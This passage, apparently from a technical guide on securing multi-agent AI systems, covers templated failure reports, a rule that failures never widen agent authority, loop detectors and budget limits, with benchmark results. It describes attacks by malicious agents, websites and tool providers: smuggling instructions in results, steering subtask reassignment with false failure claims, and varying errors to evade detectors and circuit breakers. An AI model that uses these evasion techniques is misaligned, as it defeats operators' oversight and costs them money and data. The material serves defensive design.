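2. **Work.** The database agent reaches its tool only through a gateway, which blocks any call outside the capabilities granted for the current subtask.
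3. **Report.** If the query fails, the agent selects one or more conditions from a fixed list, such as a temporary fault, refused access or a missing input. The planner receives a prepared template for each condition and nothing that the agent wrote. The agent's notes on its progress go back only to the same agent if it tries again.
4. **Repair.** The planner may repeat a subtask, change its instructions, capabilities or agent, add or remove unfinished subtasks, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. It can't alter completed work.
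5. **Check.** The orchestrator tests the repaired plan against the same policies as the original. Any capability outside the task's list needs the user's authorisation. After a fixed number of failures, the task ends.

To test this, Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the run, such as a broken document reader or a figure that turns out to be on another website. They combined these with 14 attacker goals, which a malicious file-reading agent pursued in 820 trials per system and model. Another 70 trials had no attacker. In the table, security is the share of attacks that failed, and utility is the share of trials without an attacker that the system completed correctly. Magentic-One is an orchestrator without special defences.

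| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: security / utility | GPT-5.6 Terra: security / utility | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: security / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| ControlValve without the rules | 42.2% / 75.7% | 59.1% / 68.6% | 60.2% / 55.7% |
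| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in their failure reports, so the templates account for the gain in security of about 8 to 17 percentage points. The templates also exclude useful facts. If the file agent finds that a figure is on a particular website, the template has no place for the address, and Kaer failed most tasks of this kind. Kaer's advantage over ControlValve is less certain in utility than in security. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer completed 45 of 70 trials and ControlValve completed 38, but the trials covered only 14 different tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kaer completed fewer trials than ControlValve.

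The table partly supports the objection to ControlValve. Removing its rules let the system complete more tasks but also let many more attacks through. However, Mallick and colleagues didn't test a ControlValve policy written to cover the likely failures, and such a policy might do better.

In most of the attacks that still succeeded against Kaer, the malicious agent reported success rather than failure and put its instructions in the result, which Kaer passed to the next agent without checking. The researchers added a language model that compares each result with the subtask's instructions and can reject it, using the same templates. In trials where the malicious agent always claimed success, security rose from about 87 to 96.8 percent with both GPT models. The check requires at least one more model call per completed subtask. Mallick and colleagues report no token counts or running times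 for any of the systems, so an operator would have to measure the added token use and running time.

### The attacker's remaining choice

Templates prevent an agent from sending free text to the planner, but the agent still decides when to fail and which of twelve conditions to report. If it reports one condition per failure and the task allows three failures, it can send 12³ = 1,728 different sequences. That is far fewer messages than free text allows, but enough to be useful to someone who knows how the planner tends to respond.

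One of the attacker's goals was to move a subtask to a particular agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this succeeded in 23 percent of trials against Kaer and in 54 percent against the version with free text. The malicious agent claimed that it lacked a necessary capability, so the planner gave the work to the agent that had it, which was the one the attacker wanted. An honest report would have had the same effect, and nothing in the template shows whether the claim is true.

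Mallick and colleagues also consider an agent that reports missing inputs in order to collect other agents' results. Kaer limits this because each report uses up part of the failure allowance and the agent can receive only results that the policies let it see. The agent may still see more than its subtask requires. Policies for the supplier report should therefore strictly limit which agents may receive the purchasing records, even if all the agents belong to the same firm.

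A true failure report can help an attacker as much as a false one. If the supplier's accomplice exhausts the database's rate limit, the database agent correctly reports a temporary fault, and Kaer's planner may still turn to the search agent. The task already permits web searches for recent news, so the new plan passes every check and lets in the supplier's own figures. Preventing this requires a rule about the fallback itself.

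### A rule for fallbacks

A failure may narrow the agents' authority but should never widen it without separate approval. Outsiders can cause failures, and a failure isn't evidence that the user wants the agents to have more access. If a failure alone could widen the agents' authority, anyone able to cause one could give them more.

Let A₀ be the authority at the start of a run, Aₙ the authority after n failures, and G everything that a person has separately approved in the meantime. The rule requires

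Aₙ ⊆ A₀ ∪ G

for every n, which means that the agents never have any authority beyond what they started with and what a person added. The attacker can choose the number, timing and kind of failures without enlarging either set on the right. Kaer applies the same condition to capabilities. Each grant holds for one subtask and one agent, and lapses if the planner assigns the subtask to a different agent.

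Whether the rule stops a given redirection depends on what counts as authority. A list of tools isn't enough. The operator should specify:

- the data that the agents may read and change, and where they may send it
- the conditions they have to meet before an action, such as a scan before an upload
- the sources that may supply each important fact

Under these definitions, uploading a file without the required scan widens authority, even if the agent was always allowed to use the upload tool. So does taking delivery figures from the supplier, whose website the operator had approved only as a news source. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question how restrictions can keep their meaning while a workflow changes. Describing data and effects instead of tool names partly solves this problem. Otherwise, permission to "read deliveries" could mean one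 table in the original plan and the whole database in the fallback.

| Fallback for the delivery figures | What changes | Allowed without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copy with the same read-only limits | Nothing, if the operator has listed it as a source | Yes |
| Last month's export | The data are older | Yes, if listed as a source; the report gives the date |
| The supplier's published figures | An interested party supplies the evidence about itself | No |
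| A maintenance account for the live database | The agents can read every supplier's records and change orders | No |
| No figures | The report is less complete | Yes, with a notice |

Code that the model can't bypass also has to enforce the rule at the moment of action. Ma and colleagues built such a control, ARGUS, which attaches each requirement to the action itself, so the requirement still applies when the agent switches tools. A scan counts only for the exact file contents and destination it covered. ARGUS also tests proposed recovery plans on copies, which catches plans that back up a file only after changing it.

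In 864 runs, agents lost a required protection 97 times, all in the one-third of runs that did not use ARGUS. The absence of losses with ARGUS is expected of a correctly built gate, and it depends on every route to a sensitive action passing through that gate. Some agents gave up when ARGUS only refused an action. When safeguards failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also listed the missing conditions and how to meet them.

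The rule doesn't help if A₀ is too broad to begin with, as with the accounting agent that had write access it never needed. It also doesn't guarantee that the task gets done, because an attacker can still cause enough failures to leave the report without delivery figures.

### When the only working fallback needs more access

Suppose the read-only account for the purchasing database stops working, the backup copy is damaged, and the last export doesn't cover the relevant period. The contract renewal is due tomorrow. Only the maintenance account still works, and the planner proposes to use it.

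The code that enforces the rule compares the proposal with A₀ and blocks it, because the account can change orders and read other suppliers' records. Work on the rest of the report can continue. A request then goes to the database administrator through a channel that the agents can't write to. It states which account failed, what access the plan requires and for how long. These details come from the gateway's log, because text from an agent or an error message could steer the administrator as easily as the planner. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) suggests that a separate model evaluate any proposed policy change. Such a model could screen requests, but its approval shouldn't replace the administrator's.

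The administrator first checks independently whether and why the account has failed. If the access is justified, it can usually be much narrower than what the fallback offers. The agents need two years of one supplier's delivery records, so the administrator can create a read-only view of those records that expires after an hour. ARGUS used a similar restricted view to complete a database task safely after an access check had failed.

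Even this approval may become invalid before the agents act on it. In scripted tests, Ma and colleagues revoked or changed an authorisation, let it expire, or made the authorisation service unavailable between planning and action. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier approval let all 112 operations through, while a version that rechecked it immediately before each operation rejected all 112.

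If the administrator refuses or doesn't answer, the report goes out with a notice in place of the delivery figures, so that no agent invents them. To keep the planner from asking repeatedly, Kaer records a refusal and rejects the same repair if the planner proposes it again for that failure.

In a genuine outage, the purchasing department loses some time or a section of the report because of the rule. It loses the same in an attack, but without the rule the attacker could have given agents that read hostile web pages an account that can change orders. To avoid the wait, it is safer to prepare a second read-only account, with its own quota and access only to delivery records, that the agents may use from the start than to approve the maintenance account in advance for emergencies. Advance approval would make the maintenance account part of A₀, and anyone who could disable the other sources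 could then bring it into use.

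## Detecting loops that make no progress

A fallback rule keeps failures from widening the agents' access, but the orchestrator can follow it and still request the delivery figures repeatedly. Analysing the code before deployment shows where such a loop could form. To catch one during a run, the operator needs a detector, a program that reads the calls and results while the agents work and raises an alarm.

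Loop detectors range from those that trigger only on exact repeats to those that ignore repetition and measure only whether the task has advanced.

| Detector | What it records | When it fires | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls and results | Every call with its result | The same pair occurs again | Loops in which a call or result changes slightly | One lookup per call |
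| Repeated state and action | Selected facts about the task, and the proposed action | The agent proposes an action it has already taken in the same state | Loops in which one of the selected facts keeps changing | Someone has to choose the facts for each application |
| Alternating pattern | The order of recent calls, by kind | A sequence occurs several times in a row | Cycles with varying steps in between | Labels for the calls, and some false alarms |
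| Approximate similarity | Features of each step, such as its length and duration | Recent stretches of work resemble each other | Loops whose steps look varied | Tuning, and many false alarms |
| No verified progress | An outside measure of how much work is done | The measure stays flat for a set number of calls | Loops that raise the measure without real progress | A reliable check for each kind of task |

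### Identical calls with identical results

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a paper from October, give a formal definition of a repeat. Let aₜ be the agent's tool call at step t and oₜ the result. A function κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. The signature of the step is

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ),

and the step is a repeat (sₜ = 1) if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. Otherwise sₜ = 0. The two results have to match byte for byte. A run counts as looping if it contains at least one repeat.

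Here is the definition applied to six steps by the database agent, which needs two years of deliveries from supplier 417.

| Step | Call | Result | sₜ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliveries, supplier 417, year 2025 | Timeout | 0 | First call |
| 2 | Deliveries, year 2025, supplier 417 | Timeout | 1 | Step 1 with the arguments in another order, and the same result |
| 3 | Deliveries, supplier 417, year 2024 | Timeout | 0 | Different year |
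| 4 | Deliveries, supplier 417, year 2025 | 212 rows | 0 | Same call as steps 1 and 2, but a new result |
| 5 | Deliveries, supplier 417, year 2024 | 198 rows | 0 | Same call as step 3, but a new result |
| 6 | Deliveries, supplier 417, year 2025 | The same 212 rows | 1 | Same call and result as step 4 |

Step 6 is wasteful because the agent already has these rows. Step 2 also meets the definition, but it is a sensible retry after a timeout. A single repeat is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and practical detectors wait for more repeats. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, flags a run as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, so it would not have flagged this run.

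Some detectors compare only the calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that fires when the same call occurs twice within a set number of steps. With a window of two steps and the arguments in a standard order, it would flag steps 2, 4, 5 and 6, including both steps that fetched the data. This kind of error is common. Chen and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on CodeGym, a set of programming puzzles that agents solve through tool calls. They found that 30 percent of the model's repeated calls returned something new.

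Across six models, an average of 59.5 percent of runs with an exact repeat failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. Hard tasks may cause both the repeats and the failures, so stopping the repeats wouldn't necessarily prevent the failures.

The detector needs a log separate from the text that the model reads. Many agents summarise their history when it grows too long, and Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3 percent of tasks when this was done, compared with 29.0 percent when it was not. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest completed call from the agent's history, and the model immediately repeated that call in 48.8 percent of cases, up from 3.3 percent. Summaries that listed earlier actions hardly helped. A hostile tool that returns very long results might therefore cause loops just by filling the history, and a detector that relied on the summary could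 lose the evidence at the same time.

### Repeated state and action pairs

Repeating an action makes sense if the situation has changed, so LoopRoute, the program presented in *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), counts how often an agent takes the same action in the same state. It identifies the state by a key built from selected facts, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. The key leaves out the step number and the growing history because those change even in a loop. If the agent has already taken an action twice under the same key, LoopRoute intercepts the third attempt before it runs. An operator who pays for each tool call saves the cost of that call, but not the cost of the model's proposal.

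Yu and colleagues tested this on text games with Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. They counted a run as repetitive if Jev, working alone, took the same action three or more times in the same state.

| Game | Runs | Runs with repetition | Of these, failed | Failed without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 134 | 44 | 30 | 0 |
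| MapReader (finding and fetching) | 100 | 64 | 61 | 0 |
| Cooking | 100 | 51 | 44 | 2 |

Repetition was thus a good warning sign, but some repetitive runs still succeeded. In ALFWorld, 14 of 44 did, so a detector that ended every repetitive run would have stopped nearly a third of them unnecessarily. In MapReader, the same rule would have stopped only 3 successful runs out of 64. The difference between the games is a reason for operators to measure how often repetitive runs succeed on their own tasks before letting an alarm end a run. The rates may also differ for models that reason before they act.

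An agent can do damage before it starts repeating itself. In the cooking game, one wrong step can ruin an ingredient. When GPT-6 Astra took over after each alarm, 17 of 100 games still failed, all because of an irreversible action Jev had taken. Loop detection therefore can't replace a check before an agent sends an email or changes an order.

Choosing the facts for the key takes work. Yu and colleagues wrote a different key for each game and also varied the rules for resetting the counts. For the database agent, the key might contain the months of data received so far, the sources already tried and the last error code. If the key also includes the time of the last response, no state repeats and the detector never finds a loop. If it leaves out the months received, a query that is making progress looks like a loop.

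### Alternating patterns

An agent can also cycle through several actions. The database agent might alternate between querying the live database and trying last month's export, with slightly different arguments each time. A detector of alternating patterns reduces each call to a label and looks for recurring sequences of labels.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) presents ToolPulse, a program that monitors coding agents and raises an alarm when the same sequence of calls occurs three times in a row. It labels each call by what the call did, such as "search", "edit" or "test run with failure". In a pilot study, tool names alone didn't distinguish useful iteration from a loop. With the more descriptive labels, ToolPulse raised 48 of these alarms over 1,080 runs, and a language model used as a judge rated 29 of them as justified.

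*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors with human judgement on 200 runs of coding agents. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that the reviewers agreed with, and recall is the share of the cases the reviewers identified that the detector also found.

| What the detector looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical calls without a change of state | 86% | 85% |
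| Steps whose result nothing later uses | 83% | 81% |
| Repeated retries or alternation between tools | 79% | 76% |
| Agents too entangled to separate, for example passing work back and forth | 64% | 59% |

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the 200 runs include the 80 that the researchers used to tune the detectors. The ranking is more informative, and it shows that patterns within one agent's calls are much easier to detect than patterns between agents.

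### Approximate similarity

An agent that rewords every query may not exactly repeat its calls or their order. To catch these loops, ToolPulse has another detector that turns each step into a list of numbers, including the length of the model's reasoning, the length of the result, the running time and whether there was an error. The detector compares three consecutive stretches of work and fires if all three are similar.

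This detector raised most of ToolPulse's alarms, 1,841 in 570 runs, and the judge considered 1,134 of them (62 percent) justified. The share was low partly because one version of the program kept firing on consecutive steps. In the other three versions, 70 percent of these alarms were justified, and the rest interrupted the agent without good reason.

An agent that checks similar things one after another is often doing careful work. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the full history, agents made calls that nearly duplicated earlier ones in 76 percent of tasks, and the odds of failure were about a third lower in those tasks.

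A narrower similarity check works better for failing tools. ToolPulse also raises an alarm when the same tool produces the same type of error twice within a few steps and the agent has changed nothing in between, even if the arguments differ. Of 154 such alarms, the judge considered 110 justified. An operator who expects induced failures could start with this detector, because it catches an agent that keeps rewording a query to an unavailable database.

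### Progress that someone else has checked

All these detectors look for similarity between steps, so anyone who can vary the results can defeat them. If the company that hosts the database adds a new request number to every error message, no two results match byte for byte and sₜ stays at 0. Ignoring small differences helps a little. When Chen and colleagues treated results with a similarity of at least 0.9 as equal, their detector yielded 9 percent more training examples. However, a hostile tool can get around this by varying its text more.

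A new result doesn't necessarily mean progress. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the full history, tasks with repeated calls that returned something new had about twice the odds of failure of tasks without them. For exact repeats, the odds ratio was 1.6.

The alternative is to measure completed work. For the supplier report, a program outside the agents could count how many of the 24 months have delivery rows that match the manufacturer's own invoices. If the count doesn't rise over ten calls, the alarm goes off, no matter how varied the calls were. The defence that *Bounded Autonomy* tested also uses verified completion, which affects budgets.

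*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) runs a genetic analysis in 16 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model. After each step, ordinary code checks whether the expected files exist, contain data and have the right basic structure. Over 16 runs, the model failed to report success 15 times when the files were fine, and the check corrected its report. In six of those cases, the model had used up its limit of 200 tool calls on work that was already complete. Running the check during the step as well could have ended those loops much earlier.

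But the check caught only 39 of 87 artificial faults. A file can exist and have the right structure while its numbers are wrong. A comparison with stored reference results caught all 12 such files, but a reference exists only when somebody already knows the answer. The manufacturer has no reference report, so it has to use its invoices instead, which don't record defects.

A progress measure has to come from a source that the attacker can't influence. If the program counted rows from the database without comparing them with the invoices, the hosting company could invent a few rows per call and keep the run going. Even if it returned only real rows, it could release one month of data every nine calls and never trigger an alarm set at ten calls without progress. The agents would eventually get the data, but only after more than 200 calls. The operator can limit this by setting a maximum cost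 for each month of verified data.

Useful exploration can also leave the measure unchanged. If the database agent discovers that the supplier has two numbers after a merger, it has made progress, but the count of months stays the same. An unchanged count should therefore trigger a closer look before a stop.

### What happens after the alarm

The mildest response to a loop is to add a reminder to the model's next input. RADAgent does this when the model keeps making the same tool call, telling it to stop using tools and summarise the step. It added the reminder 14 times, and the loop stopped in 12 cases. In 4 of those 12, the step still failed, including all three loops that occurred in the same step. A reminder that only requires the model to stop can end a loop without solving the problem behind it.

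ToolPulse's reminders were less effective against identical calls. It raised 164 alarms after three identical calls in a row. The agent switched to another action after 80 of them and kept repeating the call after the other 84. In 60 of the 80 cases, a new series of identical calls began later in the same task, so 20 corrections lasted. The agent responded much better to alarms about repeated errors with no change in between, making a real correction after 100 of the 110 justified alarms. The difference may be because error messages often indicate something to fix.

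Longer advice didn't help overall. Agents made a real correction after 68 percent of the short reminders, compared with 59 percent when the reminder included a fixed suggestion and 56 percent when a second model wrote the advice. These rates cover different mixtures of problems, so the exact order is uncertain, but an operator has little reason to pay for a second model. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the agents in their main experiment would have corrected themselves without a reminder. In the pilot, one model stopped repeating itself all three times without help.

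| Response | Test | Effect on repetition | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder or longer advice | Coding agents, 270 tasks per version (Yang and colleagues) | 20 lasting corrections after 164 alarms for identical calls | 99 to 105 tasks solved, against 101 without help |
| Reminder | Qwen3-8B on CodeGym (Chen and colleagues) | 58.7% of tasks looped, against 57.3% without it | 23.7% solved, against 25.1% |
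| Refusing the call and returning the old result | Same | The model proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, against 69.8% | 25.3% solved |
| Ending the run | Same | 13.1 steps per task, against 15.0 | 21.7% solved |
| Retraining the model on its own loops | Same | 6.1% of tasks looped | 25.9% solved |
| Replacing the repeated action with the next best | Jev on MapReader (Yu and colleagues) | 42 excess repeats, against 5,462 | 62% solved, against 39% |
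| Letting a stronger model take two actions | Same | 282 excess repeats | 97% solved |

Refusing repeated calls reduces the load on the tool but not the model's token use. Qwen3-8B still generated every refused call in full, and its token use rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900 per task. In the supplier-report system, refusing repeated calls would save database queries but leave most of the token bill.

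The MapReader results also show that an agent can stop repeating itself and still fail. Picking the next best action removed nearly all excess repeats, but 38 of 100 tasks still failed. With help from the stronger model, more repeats remained, but only 3 tasks failed. The timing of the help also mattered. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues gave Jev about the same amount of help at random moments, one action at a time, and it solved 74 percent of tasks instead of 99 percent.

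A stronger model can help only if there is a way to make progress, as there was in these games. If the database never responds, the stronger model costs more per call and still gets no figures. Only operators who control their model can retrain it. DeLoop halved Qwen3-8B's token use with hardly any change in its success rate, and raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

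Some loops will continue despite any reminder. Guo and colleagues replaced the model with a program scripted to ignore all reminders, and it continued until it reached the limit on calls. The script guaranteed that result, but the test is a good one for operators to copy because it confirms that the limit works even when reminders don't.

### Loops that run through several agents

A detector inside one agent compares only that agent's calls. When the orchestrator reassigns the delivery subtask, the database agent often starts with an empty history and its detector with an empty log. If the orchestrator also words the request differently each time, every request looks new to the agent even though the plan is repeating.

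*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which two hostile websites lead a shopping agent and a research agent to delegate a task to each other until the run reaches its iteration limit. Registering a role, opening a link and delegating a survey each look ordinary on their own. The false rule that drives the cycle also becomes harder to recognise as it passes between agents, because each agent's summary leaves out more about where the rule came from.

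Even without an attacker, a system can fail to pass a problem to the next level of recovery. RADAgent is supposed to retry a failed step once from a clean state and then call a repair agent. In a test with a missing file and no backup, it retried the step five times and never called the repair agent.

Two additions make such loops visible. The first is a shared task identifier, which stays the same however the orchestrator words the request. The program around the orchestrator should attach it to something the finished report needs, such as the delivery figures. The second is a common event record for all agents. He and colleagues convert the logs of different coding agents into a single format that holds, for each event, its type, text, tool call, result and outside effects, along with the step that led to it and the agent responsible. The supplier report's record might look like this:

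| Event | Identifier | Orchestrator's request | Database agent's call | Result | Verified months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery figures | Fetch two years of deliveries | All deliveries, 2024 and 2025 | Timeout | 0 |
| 2 | Delivery figures | Get quarterly totals | Totals, first quarter of 2024 | Timeout | 0 |
| 3 | Delivery figures | List goods received | Goods receipts, 2024 | Timeout | 0 |
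| 4 | Delivery figures | Find late shipments | Shipments after the due date | Timeout | 0 |

Each request and each call is new, so a detector in either agent raises no alert. A program that groups the events by identifier finds four assignments, four timeouts and no verified data. The program can also find agents that delegate to each other by tracing each event back to the step that led to it. If the same agent appears twice in that chain with the same identifier, the task has returned to an agent that already had it. The first return may be a legitimate request for clarification, but the third rarely is.

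The gateway that carries the calls should write this record, not the agents or their models, because a compromised database agent could report successes that never happened or file its calls under a different identifier. Any request without a known identifier should count against the run as a whole.

### Choosing a threshold

An early alarm interrupts agents that would have recovered, and a late one lets a loop run up costs. The best point depends on what each mistake costs. Assume that in 1,000 supplier reports the database has a temporary outage 100 times and fails permanently 10 times. In a temporary outage, each retry has an even chance of success. The alarm fires at failure number k and brings in an employee, who spends five minutes on it at $60 an hour, or $5. Then

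false alarms = 100 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹ and wasted repeats = 10 × (k − 1).

Only repeats during permanent failures count as wasted, because repeats during other failures usually lead to the data. The table leaves out the resources used to handle the ten real alarms because they are the same for every k.

| Alarm at failure number | False alarms | Wasted repeats | Total cost if a repeat costs 5 cents | Total cost if a repeat costs $3 |
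|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 | $251 | $280 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | $126 | $185 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 30 | $64 | $153 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 40 | $33 | $151 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 50 | $18 | $166 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 90 | $5 | $271 |

Each call costs the database agent about five cents in tokens, which is low enough to justify waiting through more failures before raising an alarm. At $3 per call, the cost for the accounting agent that ran up $50,000, the alarm should come at the fourth or fifth failure. If an attacker makes the database fail permanently in 500 of the 1,000 runs, the best threshold drops to the fifth failure for five-cent calls and the first for $3 calls.

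An automatic reminder costs far less than an employee's time, so it can come earlier, but it shouldn't come immediately. Yang and colleagues first sent a reminder after two identical calls, then raised the threshold to three because agents often recovered on their own. In one pilot run, reminders after a failure led the agent to write a workaround before it installed the missing software, which was the obvious fix.

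Waiting too long is also a problem, because a stuck agent gets harder to rescue. Yu and colleagues compared thresholds on 60 extra tasks. Calling the stronger model at the second attempt at the same action solved 53 tasks and took 1,006 requests to that model. Calling it at the third attempt also solved 53 but took 833 requests, while waiting for the fourth solved 47 and took 975. With one run per task, these differences are only a rough guide.

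A hostile provider can easily evade a threshold on consecutive failures. If the alarm fires at the fifth failure in a row, the provider can let every fifth call succeed with a harmless but useless answer. The system can prevent this by counting all failures under one task identifier and not resetting the count after a success.

Some legitimate work produces long series of identical results. If an export takes six minutes and the agent checks every minute, the tool will return "running" about five times, and every result after the first is a repeat under the definition in *DeLoop*. *DeLoop* exempts commands whose results depend on time, intentional batch work, and tests that the agent reruns after a change. Its duplicate-step detector raised more false alarms without these exemptions.

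The operator can give status checks their own rule, with a fixed interval between checks and a deadline, such as 15 minutes for an export that normally takes six. Without the deadline, the tool's provider, which controls the answer, could exploit the exemption by returning "running" forever.

Repeated testing and fixing needs a different rule. A coding agent may run the same test ten times and get the same failure while it narrows down the cause. If the state key includes a fingerprint of the program's files, each edit creates a new state and the rerun doesn't count as a repeat. But an agent that only adds and removes a blank line also changes the fingerprint. Also counting the edits since the number of passing tests last rose would catch that agent, provided it can't edit the tests.

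## Setting budgets that failures cannot reset

A hostile tool can vary its errors enough to evade a loop detector, so an operator also needs to cap the total resources a run can use, whether or not a loop is detected. Most agent systems already have limits, but each usually covers one resource in one part of the system. A new sub-agent or plan created after a failure often starts with a full budget.

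### What each limit covers

| Limit on | What it restricts | What an induced loop can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Model calls in one run of one agent | Make each turn longer, call several tools per turn, or start another run |
| Retries | Repeats of one operation | Change the operation slightly, or replan |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Call paid tools and delay the work |
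| Money | Every service whose price the program knows | Delay the work, or run up charges that arrive late |
| Time | The length of one run | Spend quickly, especially with agents in parallel |
| Result size | What one tool result adds to the history | Return many small results |
| Number of sub-agents | How many agents a run may create | Give the same agent the same work again |

The accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill in less than an hour, so a one-hour time limit would not have stopped it. A spending limit most closely tracks the harm the operator wants to prevent, but it works only if the program has every price and receives prompt notice of each charge. The operator also needs a deadline, because a stalled run can miss the contract renewal while spending almost nothing.

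Limits on result size can harm an agent's work if they remove facts it still needs. *Persistent Billable State* compared ways of shortening the history, using two models on 12 tasks that depended on earlier tool results. Agents solved 2 tasks with each model when the program deleted older results, but 10 with one model and 11 with the other when ordinary code replaced those results with short summaries of the facts. On a second set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 30 percent more than summarising them.

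### What two common frameworks do by default

LangChain's LangGraph framework represents an agent workflow as a graph of steps called nodes. LangChain's *Graph API* describes a limit on super-steps, rounds in which all the ready nodes run in parallel. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that the OpenAI Agents SDK limits turns. Tessl's *Core agents*, a copy of the SDK's documentation for version 0.6.0, lists the default limit.

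| | LangGraph for Python | LangGraph for JavaScript | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default limit | 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4 | 25 super-steps | 10 turns |
| Scope | One run | One run | One call to the runner, including handoffs to other agents |
| At the limit | An error ends the run | An error ends the run | An error, or a final answer that the developer has prepared |

The Python default of 10,007 super-steps barely limits spending. A simple agent alternates between a model node and a tool node, so it could make about 5,000 model calls. Even if each call read only the 8,000 tokens of starting context, the calls would use 40 million tokens in total and cost about $120. The JavaScript default of 25 super-steps stops the same agent after 12 or 13 calls, but it still allows a lot of parallel work. A workflow that starts 50 sub-agents in every super-step could run 1,250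 of them within that limit.

In the OpenAI SDK, a handoff continues the same loop and turn count. However, the developer passes the turn limit to each call of the runner, and nested agents don't inherit it. An orchestrator that calls the database agent as a tool therefore needs a separate way to count turns across those calls.

The limit set in the code may also differ from the one the deployed system enforces. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the hosted version of the same program still stopped at 25. A limit that is higher than intended is more expensive. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, one of the company's packages rejects any limit below 25 and uses the next configured value or the default instead, so an operator who sets a strict limit of 15 may get a much higher one. The only reliable check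 is to run a harmless endless loop on the deployed system and see where it stops.

Ending a run with an error creates two further problems. First, the finished work may be lost. The developer nirgi found this with LangGraph (*What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*), and another developer reported it for the OpenAI SDK (*MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*). Second, a scheduler that restarts crashed runs may treat the error as a crash and give the loop a new budget. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how to avoid both problems by having the workflow check how many steps remain and return what it has before the error occurs. OpenAI's prepared final answer serves the same purpose.

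These limits may not count retries. LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* has developers set retries and timeouts for each node, separately from the super-step limit. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which runs the nodes on Temporal's workflow service, gives an example with three attempts per node. A retried node restarts from the beginning. If it contains a whole ten-turn run of the database agent, three attempts use 442,500 input tokens, but LangGraph may count them as one super-step.

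In LangGraph, a retry counter for the whole run should be kept outside the graph, because any node can write to any part of the workflow's shared state. LangChain also documents how to clear counters kept in that state between attempts. Users of other frameworks, such as CrewAI, should check in their installed version what counts toward the limit, whether nested agents have their own limits, and what happens to finished work when the limit is reached.

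### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Engineers who run large server networks have long known that clients can prolong an outage by retrying. They counter this with three techniques that also help with agents.

Backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, slows a loop down but doesn't end it. Waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, for example, add up to 63 seconds, enough to outlast a rate limit that resets every minute. A small random variation in the waits, called jitter, keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment. Ordinary code should do the waiting and retrying, since its retries use no tokens.

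A retry budget limits retries to a share of all requests. Suppose the manufacturer's systems send 1,000 database queries an hour and may try each one four times. In a total outage, the database receives 4,000 queries an hour without a retry budget and 1,100 with a budget of 10 percent. The budget protects the database and the shared quota, but errors reach the agents sooner. The agents may then replan sooner, so the token bill doesn't necessarily fall.

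A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It starts closed, so calls pass through. After a set number of failures, it opens and immediately refuses every call. After a pause, it lets one test call through, then closes if the call succeeds or reopens if it fails.

A hostile provider can exploit this by answering the test calls and failing the rest. If the breaker opens after five failures and pauses for a minute, the provider can still cause up to 300 failed calls an hour, or about $15 in tokens at five cents a call. An open breaker also refuses calls so quickly that an agent may use up its turns faster than before, unless the program removes the tool or ends the subtask. Because an open breaker is a failure that can trigger a fallback, the rule that failures must not widen authority applies to it too.

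All three techniques limit how often calls happen. A run that continues overnight can still become expensive, so it also needs a cap on the total.

### Separate limits in the supplier report

Suppose the operator has given the orchestrator a limit of 20 cycles and each sub-agent a limit of ten turns per assignment. The database then fails permanently. The orchestrator spends its first cycle on the news and assigns the delivery subtask in each of the other 19. With the token counts from the cost estimate, the run uses:

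- 2,802,500 input tokens for the database agent, or 147,500 for each of 19 assignments
- 445,000 for the orchestrator's 20 cycles
- 41,000 for the search agent

That is about 3.3 million tokens, or $9.87 instead of the normal $0.53, and the writing agent never starts. If the scheduler treats the orchestrator's limit as a crash and restarts the run three times, the total cost is $39.46. Token budgets for individual agents would fail in the same way. With *N* assignments and an allowance of *a* tokens for each, the total can reach *N* × *a*, and the failures increase *N*.

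Now suppose that all agents share one allowance of 400,000 tokens, more than twice the normal use, and that restarts do not reset the count. The search agent finishes, the database agent fails throughout two full assignments, and the allowance runs out two turns into the third. The run costs $1.18 but produces no report, because the delivery subtask has used the tokens that the writing agent needed. A shared cap limits the operator's spending, but it does not prevent one subtask's failures from stopping the others.

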